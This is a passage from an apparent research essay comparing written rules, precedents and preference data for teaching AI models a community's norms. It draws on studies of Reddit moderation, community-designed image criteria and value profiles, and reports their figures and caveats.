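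| Information given | Rules offered as answers | Jev: exact accuracy | Jev: violated rule found | Laya: exact accuracy | Laya: violated rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | All | 52.7% | 37.1% | 38.1% | 1.6% |
| Written rules and precedents | All | 65.1% | 62.3% | 36.7% | 5.4% |
| Precedents | Those in the precedents | 72.5% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 28.6% |
| Written rules and precedents | Those in the precedents | 71.1% | 66.0% | 48.9% | 10.2% |

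When Jev could still choose from every rule, adding precedents raised its exact accuracy by 12.35 points. Jev identified the violated rule far more often and recognised compliant comments almost as well as before (67.8%, down from 68.3%). The improvement was similar when the researchers took precedents only from the benchmark's training data and tested a fuller version of Jev's input on separate comments.

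The gain was smaller on PluRule's full test set, which covers many more communities. Jev's exact accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.6%, while a system that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. Large communities have more past decisions to search, so the closest precedents are probably more relevant there. On a separate test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories, precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6%.

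These results show that cases can make written rules more useful, but they give less support to the claim that adding written rules to cases helps. In the six subreddits, when Jev already had the precedents and a shortened list of answers, adding the rules' text lowered its exact accuracy slightly, from 72.5% to 71.1%. On the full test set, adding it made almost no difference. In the Facebook test, Jev did slightly better with precedents alone when the researchers replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes, so it was evidently learning from the cases themselves.

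The written rules helped where the precedents had gaps. On the full test set, Jev found 26.5% of the violated rules when it had only the five precedents and could choose only from the rules they involved. When it also had all the written rules and could choose any of them, including those absent from the precedents, it found 43.9%. A forum's written rules are therefore most useful for situations that its moderators have rarely or never faced, including violations of newly adopted rules.

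### When precedents don't help

Laya's results were much less consistent. With every rule available, precedents lowered its exact accuracy by 1.4 points in the six subreddits, raised it by 1.4 points on the full test set, and raised it from 6.2% to 15.5% on the Facebook policy. Without precedents in the Facebook test, Laya flagged every violating sentence but seldom chose the right policy.

In a further test on offensive tweets, the same kind of precedents helped Jev but hurt Laya. The researchers measured how often each system scored a randomly chosen offensive tweet above a randomly chosen inoffensive one. Precedents raised this figure from 79% to 82% for Jev and lowered it from 80% to 70% for Laya. With precedents, Laya also labeled many more tweets as offensive.

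The benefit of precedents depends on the model as well as on the quality of the past decisions. A forum with careful records could add them to its assistant and make it worse, or lose an earlier benefit by changing to another model. A single summary score might hide the damage. On another dataset of offensive posts, precedents reduced Laya's accuracy from 56.1% to 43.3% but raised its F1 score from 57.3% to 59.3%. F1 combines the share of offensive posts a system catches with the share of posts it flags that are actually offensive. Mazzoni and Failla tested only two systems, so they can't tell which feature of Laya caused the difference.

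They also warn that precedents can carry past inconsistency and bias into new decisions. If moderators of a history forum had been stricter with newcomers than with established contributors, a model given similar past cases would be more likely to continue the practice. The study also covers only judging comments, and a model that can recognise a shallow answer about Rome from similar removed answers may still be unable to write a deep one. Mazzoni and Failla supplied the precedents when the systems made each decision and did not train either system on them, so the results don't show what training on the same cases would do.

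### Written criteria as questions for annotators

The first Constitutional AI experiment combined written principles with preference data in training, but neither came from a particular community. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a project in Montreal, came closer by working with 30 community organisations for two years to train a model that generates images of streets, parks and squares.

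Residents first described their reactions to pictures of existing public spaces, which gave the researchers 634 concepts. The researchers merged these into 35 criteria, which participants ranked and refined into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Each had a written definition. Accessibility, for instance, included ramps, tactile indicators and clear signs, and inclusivity included signs in several languages.

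Annotators then used the criteria to compare pairs of images. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, drawn at random, because pilot participants had found six too many to judge at once. They rated their preference on each criterion with a slider from −1 (strongly prefer the left image) to +1 (strongly prefer the right). The final dataset contains 37,710 comparisons, and unlike an ordinary preference pair, each one includes part of the reason for the choice.

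Much of that information was lost in training. The researchers used DPO, which needs one preferred and one rejected image, so they took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose an annotator finds the left-hand square slightly more comfortable and inviting because it has more trees, but strongly prefers the right-hand one for accessibility because it has a ramp. The sliders might read −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9. The left image wins by two votes to one, so the image with the ramp becomes the rejected one, even though the three ratings average +0.23 in its favour.

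The trained model produced clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs, though the residents' definitions had mentioned all three. One possible cause is the majority vote. Another is that the original model seldom drew these features, so annotators had few chances to choose them. Writing a requirement into a criterion did not ensure that the model learned it, because the criterion affected training only through annotators' choices.

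The researchers trained a single model on all the annotators' choices, which may have hidden other differences. They also recorded how annotators described their identities, and found that people with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that future work could give criteria separate weights or adapt a shared model to particular groups. With separate weights, residents could decide openly how much comfort should count relative to accessibility, instead of letting that depend on which three criteria happened to appear together.

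Residents compared images from the trained model and the original model, favouring the trained model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, with about 1,100 neutral. The trained model did better on comfort and invitingness, which had more decisive training judgments, while neutral ratings were more common for inclusivity and diversity. Two participants who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference, but most of the others leaned towards the trained model. Taking part in the discussions may have given the others a shared standard, but two people are too few to establish that.

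Mushkani (2026) argues in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes the project, that a city should treat neutral judgments as a sign of contested values that call for discussion, and not force a model to optimise them away. But the images sometimes differed too little for residents to see which better met a criterion, which may explain some of the neutral judgments. Prompts written by people led to fewer neutral ratings than prompts written by GPT-4o, probably because they produced more distinct images. A slider left at zero could mean either a conflict of values or two images that look alike, so organisers would need to ask residents why they left it there.

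## Do written rules predict what a community enforces?

Online forums publish rules against certain conduct, and their moderators leave a record of what they remove. Researchers can therefore compare a community's written norms with its decisions. This comparison is much harder for norms about what makes an answer good. If the rules predict removals poorly, a constitution copied from them may teach a model the wrong boundaries.

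### Why a rule doesn't settle its own application

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he learned from are consistent with his reading, and a second rule explaining how to apply "add 2" could also be misunderstood. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule depends on a shared practice, which people learn through training and correction.

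Hart's example of vehicles in a park supports the narrower claim that rules are clear in most cases and doubtful at the edges. Hart called this open texture. If he is right, written rules should predict most decisions and fail mainly in doubtful cases. Wittgenstein's argument allows for a worse result, in which members may agree about nearly every case because they share a practice, while an outsider who has only the words gets cases wrong that members find obvious.

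"Be civil" is a common forum rule. If one r/AskHistorians contributor tells another, "You have no idea what Procopius wrote," a moderator could reasonably treat the comment as an insult or as blunt criticism of a mistake, and the rule is too vague to settle which. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different subreddits' past removals to estimate how strongly particular phrases predicted removal. On a scale from 0 to 1, direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 across subreddits, while phrases that undermine someone's competence, including "you have no idea", averaged 0.56.

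Subreddits also differed in what they accepted. Phrases that give personal advice scored much lower in one subreddit than in others, and Kim and colleagues suggest that advice forums welcome directness that other forums find intrusive. In r/History, "holy shit" scored 0.84, compared with an average of 0.50. A newcomer to r/History could not tell from the rule "be civil" whether swearing at nobody in particular was acceptable.

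### Predicting removals in 97 subreddits

Kim and colleagues' main experiment compared models that had learned from past removals with a model that could read the rules. The data came from an earlier research team, which recorded new comments in 2016 and 2017 and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Kim and colleagues added ordinary comments so that half the comments were removed ones and half were retained. For each of 97 subreddits, they fine-tuned a copy of BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on between 2,600 and 248,000 comments. They also asked ChatGPT to judge comments without this training, and tested every model on 100 comments from each subreddit.

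Their main measure was F1. If $P$ (precision) is the share of flagged comments that moderators had actually removed, and $R$ (recall) is the share of removed comments that the model flagged, the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments, and a model flags 40, including 32 of those 50. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.64 and its F1 is 0.71. A model that flagged all 100 comments would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 around 0.7 is only slightly better than flagging everything. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model gives a random removed comment a higher score than a random retained one, which would be 50% if the model were guessing.

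| Model | What it had to go on | F1 | Removed comment scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one per subreddit | That subreddit's past removals | 0.81 | 90% |
| BERT, one for all | Pooled removals from 60 subreddits, without names | 0.73 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 | 72% |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | Neither | 0.56 | 59% |

Giving ChatGPT only the subreddit's name raised its F1 by 14 points, presumably because it had learned something about these large forums, or at least their subjects, from its training text. Adding the rules did not improve F1 further, and even the pooled model, whose input did not include a comment's subreddit, did better than ChatGPT with the rules.

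Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that about 70% of violations are widely recognised misconduct, such as incivility, hate speech and spam, so the rules gave ChatGPT little new information. The 70% figure comes from *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), an earlier study of Reddit moderation. The second is that readers often cannot infer the criteria for more specific rules from the official wording. If the first explanation were sufficient, ChatGPT should have scored well above 0.70. A general concept of incivility was evidently not enough to predict which comments these moderators would remove for it.

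The two-point drop is weak evidence that rules hurt ChatGPT's performance, because it had to answer a different question in each case. Given the subreddit's name, it had to say whether moderators would delete the comment. Given the rules, it had to say whether they prohibited the comment, and the published template for that prompt doesn't include the name. Moderators sometimes remove comments that no rule forbids and miss others that break one, so the correct answers can differ. A cleaner experiment would have kept the name and the question the same and added only the rules. Prompt wording is less likely to explain the gap between ChatGPT and the trained models, which is much larger.

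### Where the rules helped

In some subreddits, the rules clearly improved ChatGPT's F1, which rose from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball, from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games and from 0.72 to 0.80 in r/conspiracy. The trained models reached 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90 in the same subreddits. These subreddits are not typical, because Kim and colleagues chose them because the trained models did so much better there. Since the average across all 97 subreddits fell slightly, the rules must have lowered ChatGPT's score in many of the others.

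In r/fantasyfootball, where members pick imaginary teams of real players, phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal. The forum's rules prohibit separate threads about a member's own team. A model could not work that out from general ideas of good behaviour, and an outsider would think the forum was for asking which player to use. Written rules are most informative about local conventions like this one, but this rule was difficult to apply in the experiment because the data did not show whether a comment came from a prohibited thread or a permitted one.

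The trained models also learned criteria that are hard to find in any rule. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted removal. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. Place names such as "Utah" also scored unusually high in that subreddit, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement of the rule against off-topic comments.

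However, a model can predict removals well without learning the norm behind them. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators ("mod") without criticising them, and 16 of 60 trained models flagged every one. In about a sixth of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". If the 90% figure comes from the balanced sample, the true removal rate was probably nearer a third, because moderators normally remove only about 5% of comments. Few moderators would endorse a rule against mentioning them, but a model trained on their decisions can behave as if there were one.

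### Asking models which rule a comment broke

In Kim and colleagues' study, ChatGPT judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models more context. The researchers built their benchmark from about 10 million comments by Reddit moderators. A text-matching model found those that closely resembled a current rule of the same subreddit, and a language model checked that the moderator was enforcing the rule and not just discussing it. When three of the researchers labelled 100 of the moderators' comments by hand, the automatic labels were right for 96.

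The finished benchmark, which Mazzoni and Failla used to test precedents, has 13,371 pairs of violating and compliant comments from 1,989 subreddits, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. Comments count as compliant if moderators took no action on them. The model reads the subreddit's description and all its rules, then chooses a rule or "none". A model that always answered "none" would score 50%.

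GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored at most 57.7%. It correctly passed 72% of the compliant comments but chose the correct rule for only 43% of the violations. Giving it the earlier discussion, the original post and information about who wrote what raised its accuracy by less than three percentage points. The open models that Kachwala and colleagues tested, from the Qwen family, scored 52.4% or less.

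The scoring is strict, so a model that flags a rule-breaking comment but picks the wrong rule is marked wrong. In one example from r/santamonica, a user arguing about a hotel told another, "You must work for Dell," and went on to insult Dell. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the correct answer was the rule against calling people paid shills. As a moderator, GPT-5.2 would still have removed the comment, but under the wrong rule. The strict scoring also makes a difference for Jev, the better of Mazzoni and Failla's two systems. In the six largest subreddits, Jev used the written rules to decide correctly whether a comment broke any rule 64% of the time, but it gave the exact answer only 53% of the time.

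GPT-5.2 did best on rules that most forums share, scoring 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion. It did worse on rules closer to what r/AskHistorians cares about, scoring 47% on requiring evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models enforce universal norms better than local ones. But the test set has only 21 pairs about low effort and 46 about evidence, so those scores could easily be off by several points. Across all types of rule, how well models applied a rule was only weakly related to how widespread it was.

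Jev was less accurate on largely the same types of rule as GPT-5.2. With the written rules alone, the two models' rankings of rule types by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. The difficulty therefore probably comes from the rules or the recorded decisions rather than from one model's peculiarities. Even with the fullest version of its input, Jev scored only 52.0% overall from the written rules. Neither team tested a general-purpose model newer than GPT-5.2, and today's models would probably do better.

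PluRule can't show how much the rules helped, because every model received them. It also favours written rules, because it includes only violations that a moderator explained in words close to a written rule. This excludes removals based on unwritten norms and most removals that moderators made without explanation. But the benchmark is also unusually hard, because the compliant comments come from the same discussions as the violations, and the researchers preferred ones with low vote scores. Some comments labelled compliant may also have broken a rule without any moderator noticing.

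### When moderators disagree

A model that gets a PluRule question wrong has disagreed with one moderator's decision, and another moderator might have agreed with the model. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries recording approvals and removals in 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators took contradictory actions, for example if one removed a comment and another restored it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

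Many of these disputes were between a person and an automated moderator. Forums use these bots to remove comments containing listed words, and people often reverse the removals. One filter, meant to enforce a ban on discussing transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Alipour and colleagues give two figures for the share of disputes involving bots, 46% and 87%, that are hard to reconcile. Disputes purely between people made up about 7% of all actions if the lower figure is right, and much less if the higher one is. However, some cases may have gone undisputed only because no second moderator looked at them.

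The subjects of the disputes fit Hart's account quite well. Moderators have to guess a user's intentions to identify trolling, which made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Rules about format, such as a minimum comment length, leave little to interpret and seldom caused disputes.

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model had to approve or remove a comment, given the subreddit's name, description and rules. The researchers averaged the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals, so guessing would score about 0.5. Llama 70B, the best model, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases that people had handled, but 0.51 on cases where human moderators had contradicted each other, hardly better than guessing. The disputed cases were also harder to predict from the text for a model the researchers fine-tuned on the decisions,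 so training on past decisions doesn't remove the problem.

Disagreement between people doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because Llama 70B also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases involving a bot. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, which may not be evidence about any individual comment. The 24 subreddits had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

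Past decisions are therefore an imperfect standard for judging written rules. When a model that has read the rules disagrees with a moderator, the moderator may have misapplied them. A model trained on past removals may agree with moderators only because it has relearned a keyword filter. A community could make its records more reliable by using only decisions that several moderators have reviewed, or by giving more weight to experienced moderators. In the disputes between human moderators, the one who reversed a decision had served on average 51 days longer than the one who made it.

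But Kim and colleagues judged their trained models and ChatGPT against the same decisions, so disagreement doesn't explain why the trained models did so much better. The decisions followed patterns that the trained models could learn and that ChatGPT missed, even when it was given the rules.

### Better rules and better-informed readers

Written rules may be more useful to a model that has also seen how moderators apply them. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025), in *Asking For It*, tested this on Lemmy, a decentralised alternative to Reddit. The researchers used Lemmy's public logs to recover the rules in force when a moderator removed each comment. They trained a small model on decisions from 413 communities. For each comment, the model scored all the community's rules and selected the one most likely to apply.

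This model scored 0.86 for removals when separating removed comments from acceptable ones. An earlier design that was given the community's name but not its rules scored 0.83. The improvement is small, and the two designs differ in other ways too. The rules seemed to matter more when the researchers tested the models on 20 communities, or 20 rules, left out of the training data. Every model did worse, but those given the rules still scored higher than the others in nearly every category. A new forum with rules but no history of decisions could therefore benefit from some of what a model has learned from other forums. As in PluRule, though, the data included only removals that the researchers could match to a written rule.

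A forum could also write better rules. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used algorithms that analyze past decisions and generate written criteria to explain them. For removals in r/Jokes, a model using such criteria scored 0.904, compared with 0.923 for a model that also learned directly from the posts. The written criteria captured almost everything the full model had learned about those removals, but they came from the decisions, not from the moderators' posted rules. ChatGPT may therefore have done poorly with official rules more because forums leave out criteria they could write down than because those criteria are hard to put into words.

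### From forum rules to constitutions

Forum rules are usually much shorter than a constitution. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT the detailed text of each rule as well as its summary, but a typical rule is still brief. Rules on the servers of decentralised social networks average about 15 words, according to *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude runs to tens of thousands of words and includes reasons. Forum rules can be short because members also learn from watching what moderators remove, a shared practice of the kind Wittgenstein had in mind, which a model misses if it reads only the rules. The experiments are therefore good evidence against copying a forum's rules into a constitution, but weaker evidence against having moderators write a constitution for a model, with reasons and borderline examples.

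The rules ChatGPT read may also differ from those in force at the time of the removals. The removals date from 2016 and 2017, and Kim and colleagues don't say when they collected the rules, which could have been years later. PluRule has the same weakness, since its comments date from before March 2023 and its rules from November 2025. Van Koevering and colleagues found civility rules among the least often revised, so the delay probably matters less for "be civil" than for more specialised rules, where the exact wording should help most.

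The comparison was also uneven. The trained models learned from a median of 17,928 comments per subreddit, while ChatGPT saw no examples and had to answer without reasoning first. Few communities have that many recorded decisions. A small forum is more likely to be choosing between written rules and 50 examples, and the experiment doesn't show which would work better. It also used an older model, but GPT-5.2's results on PluRule suggest that greater ability and time to reason don't eliminate the problem. The two tasks are too different to compare scores directly.

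Finally, a moderator has to judge whatever people post, including borderline comments, whereas an assistant writes its own answers and can avoid writing anything borderline. A model that has learned to be civil can correct someone about Procopius without writing "you have no idea", and moderators in almost any forum would accept the result. The vagueness of a prohibition therefore matters less for an assistant's own conduct than these experiments suggest. Caution is less useful when a rule demands something positive, such as an in-depth answer, because the model then has to know what the community values. *VASTU* (2026), a benchmark based on Reddit votes, suggests that models struggle to recognise that too.

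## How much of a group's preferences can be put into words?

Removals show what a community forbids, but a model that answers questions also has to account for what members value. Advocates of preference data think these values are the hardest thing to put into words. Their argument draws on an idea that the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how.

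The sociologist Harry Collins added that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group rather than to any one person. The group's norms change too often for anyone to write them down, so newcomers learn them by taking part. Spangher and colleagues, who tried to measure how much of people's taste goes unsaid, cite an example from food safety in which inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

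Even if Polanyi and Collins are right, the part of a group's preferences that goes unsaid could be large or small. Researchers can estimate its size by comparing how well a model predicts people's choices from a written description of their preferences with how well it predicts them from examples of their choices.

### Summarising a person's ratings in prose

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to individuals. A language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which comments the person had found toxic, and wrote a short description of the values that might explain the ratings, called a value profile. A second model used the profile to predict how the same person had rated other items. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so it could not rely on answers it had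 already seen.

They scored each prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

$$I(V) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the model's loss given only the item $X$, and $H(Y \mid X, V)$ is its loss given both the item and the profile $V$. If $E$ is the example ratings the profile is based on, the share of their information that the profile preserves is $I(V) / I(E)$.

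Suppose the model gives someone's actual rating a probability of 50% with no information about them, 60% given their earlier ratings, and 57% given their profile instead. The earlier ratings lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.51, and the profile lowers it to 0.56. The profile therefore preserves 0.13 of the 0.18 reduction, or about 72%.

Profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Demographic details usually added little, except in the survey of political opinions, where people's political affiliation predicted many of their answers.

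The result is less conclusive than it looks. In the moral-judgment dataset, Sorensen and colleagues treated named values, rights and duties as the raters instead of people, and these are easy to describe in words. The dataset closest to an assistant's work, PRISM's ratings of chatbot answers, was too small to give a firm result. The 70% is also a share of what the second model could learn from a limited number of ratings, so omitting a person's preference from the profile could not lower the score if those ratings didn't reveal it.

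Most importantly for communities, a model derived each profile in the experiment from data about an individual. So the experiment shows that prose can hold much of what a set of ratings reveals, but not that people could have written that prose themselves. They might have done worse, or mentioned things their ratings left out. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through interviews, or correct the ones a model inferred.

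Some of the information that appears to be lost when preferences are put into prose is lost because the summary is poorly written. Profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions on all four large datasets, while profiles by two smaller models gave no significant help with toxicity. Similarly, *POPI* (2025), which trains a model to summarize users' preferences, reports that the model wrote long, generic summaries for every type of user before training, and compact summaries specific to each type afterwards.

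### One description for many people

A constitution has to describe a whole community, so Sorensen and colleagues' experiment with shared profiles is more relevant here than their work on individual ones. They drew 100 candidate profiles at random, looked for the pair that best fit everyone, and assigned each person whichever of the two fit them better. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% about political opinions. With eight profiles, the predictions were roughly as good as when each person had their own.

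On toxicity, one of the two profiles described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm. When the researchers used four profiles, the resulting groups cut across demographic categories almost evenly. Sharing profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, where people seem to disagree along more dimensions.

If people disagree mainly about one thing, a few sentences can represent most of them. But the researchers grouped people by their ratings, so the members of each group were bound to resemble each other. A forum's members have only chosen to post in the same place, so describing what they agree on may take a longer document.

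### Predicting which comments a forum will reward

*VASTU*, the benchmark based on Reddit votes, tests how well models recognise what whole communities value. It contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians. The researchers labelled a comment "high" if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and "low" if it was in the bottom 70%. They used equal numbers of both and discarded the comments in between and any that moderators had removed.

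Their main measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high comment above a randomly chosen low one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | What it had to go on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, one per subreddit | That subreddit's votes | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, one for all | Pooled votes from 15 subreddits | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression, one per subreddit | That subreddit's votes | 0.69 |
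| Logistic regression, one for all | Pooled votes from 15 subreddits | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Votes, the subreddit's description and the preceding comment | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | The subreddit's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | The comment alone | 0.58 |

Training on votes clearly worked better than prompting. However, training ModernBERT, a small text classifier, separately for each subreddit improved on pooled training by only 0.01. Kumar and colleagues' reward models gained about as little from being given a subreddit's name. Most of ModernBERT's advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from training on votes, regardless of which subreddit they came from.

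Even so, the forums seem to value different things. In a separate analysis, polite and supportive language raised a comment's predicted approval in advice forums and lowered it in gaming, science and politics forums. Writing about oneself raised it in advice forums and lowered it in science and question-and-answer forums. The pooled model could probably adjust for some of this by guessing the forum from a comment's subject. Logistic regression, a simpler method that is worse at such adjustments, gained 0.04 from separate training. The separate models did slightly better than the pooled model even though each learned from only about 4,000 comments from its own community, compared with about 60,000 for the pooled model.

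### Why prompting did badly

The prompted models' results are weak evidence against constitutions, because no prompt contained one. The prompts gave GPT-4o a subreddit's name and description, and in some versions three example comments or a list of ten universal human values, but they didn't describe what the subreddit's members look for in a comment.

GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer "HIGH" or "LOW", while ModernBERT gave each comment a graded score. With only two possible answers, AUROC is the average of the share of high comments that a model accepts and the share of low comments that it rejects. A model that accepts 20% of the high comments and rejects 96% of the low ones therefore scores 0.58. The models were prompted to predict whether a comment would be in the top 5%, although half of the test comments were. A literal reading of the prompt would have led to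 too many "LOW" answers, and with the simplest prompts the models did reject more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued.

Gemma 3 4B is a fairer comparison because it also answered only "HIGH" or "LOW". Although it is far smaller than GPT-4o, it beat GPT-4o by 0.09 after fine-tuning on votes, with the same description and preceding comment. So the votes contained information that the short description did not.

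Some of a group's preferences would be easy to write down. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty comments as low-effort, swearing as unprofessional, and gaming forums' inside jokes as irrelevant. A member could correct much of this by writing that the forum enjoys brief jokes and doesn't mind bad language. It would be harder to write down which jokes members find funny. GPT-4o also overrated comments in expert forums such as r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Neither a constitution nor a record of votes would fully solve that problem, because the model lacks some of the history needed to judge those comments.

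### Descriptions, summaries and real conversations

In CommunityBench, Lin and Wei's benchmark, written summaries helped models predict a subreddit's preferences, but raw conversations helped more. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from each subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and the top comments in individual threads, covering shared values, worldview and style of discussion. Such a summary can be accurate without helping a model choose between two comments. For example, a summary of r/AskHistorians might list evidence and rigour among the members' values, but two serious answers about Rome could both fit that description. The conversations would show how members had responded to similar answers.

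Another result suggests that models are often better at recognising a community's subject than at predicting its preferences. GPT-4o identified the community behind a set of votes 84% of the time, but picked the comment a given community preferred only 39% of the time. It identified communities almost as well when the researchers hid the votes, so it was mostly recognising what people were discussing.

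Every model also received a profile of the community, but this did not close the accuracy gap between small and popular communities. A small forum's constitution would have to explain more than a popular forum's, which can be brief because the model already has some information about that forum. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark itself, because small forums have fewer votes and their recorded preferences are less reliable.

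### How far a long list of criteria gets

Spangher and colleagues gave written criteria a much better chance of explaining people's preferences. Their dataset covers 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvoted, which papers won prizes and which jokes moderators removed. For each task, algorithms searched for written criteria that explained people's choices, drawing partly on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. A judge model scored every text on the criteria, and another model learned how much weight to give each score. The researchers compared this second model with a full model that also learned directly from the texts and people's choices.

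They measured the share of predictable preference that the criteria captured by

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

which removes the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories in response to a prompt, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or 57%.

Adding criteria helped less and less. The best eight reached 0.607, or 37% by the same formula, but reaching 0.665 took 144. The researchers estimated that an unlimited search would reach only 0.668. Better judge models would not have closed the gap either, because they would have added at most about 0.03 on any task.

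| Judgment | Who made it | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Removals on r/Jokes | Moderators | 96% |
| Upvotes on r/Jokes | Readers | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | Selection committees | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | Reviewers and editors | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | Other researchers | 58% |
| Upvotes on r/WritingPrompts | Readers | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words, so the result for r/Jokes upvotes surprised them. The test used only jokes of at least 200 characters, which left out one-liners. In general, written criteria captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when a crowd voted. The unexplained share also tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits Collins's account of knowledge that belongs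 to a group, but a crowd's total can also be hard to describe because it combines the tastes of people who disagree. For most tasks, the researchers didn't have the records of individual choices needed to separate the two explanations.

A forum that relies on expert moderators may therefore find its standards easier to write down than one that relies on votes. Writing standards for one community at a time may also help. For removals across several subreddits, criteria fitted to a single subreddit recovered more of the full model's performance than criteria fitted to all of them together. Some of what seemed impossible to put into words in the pooled data was a difference between communities.

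These shares could overestimate what a constitution can do, because the model learned the criteria's weights from people's choices, and a constitution would have to express those weights in words or leave them to the judge. The shares could also be too low, since no expert wrote any criteria for the experiment. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows a field might include what their algorithms missed, and they don't claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge.

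### What the criteria missed

To find out what the criteria had missed, two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They mostly noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. A constitution could easily name all of these qualities, but the readers often found it hard to describe them in more detail. Someone who has read thousands of stories from a forum can tell whether a twist is fresh, but a judge model given only the sentence "reward originality" has to decide what counts as original there.

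The two models favoured different kinds of stories. For a prompt about a necromancer, the model that used criteria chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue, rising tension and a strong ending. The full model chose a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Across thousands of such stories, the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Language models had written most of these stories, and no readers had voted on them, so the example doesn't show which choice people would have preferred. On real stories from r/WritingPrompts, when the two models disagreed about the best response to a prompt, the full model's choice was the readers' favourite about 1.5 times as often as the other model's.

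For r/AskHistorians, a constitution could state most of what distinguishes an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one, including its depth, use of sources and attention to the question. It would probably be less useful for choosing between two acceptable answers, which is where preference pairs are most valuable. In that choice, readers might care about how well the writer builds an argument or which detail makes a distant event understandable.

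### Stating a value and acting on it

A model can also fail to follow a norm that someone has described well. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides evidence of this. In a 57-item questionnaire, 959 Americans rated how similar they were to people with various priorities. These ratings gave each person a profile with scores for 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others.

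The researchers selected 152 contrasting profiles and asked models for advice on situations where values conflict. A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The researchers then compared the order of the values by rating with the person's own priorities, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Information given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
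|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| All 19 values, described in prose | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Selected values relevant to the question | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Selected values, plus training on those values | 0.52 | Not tested |

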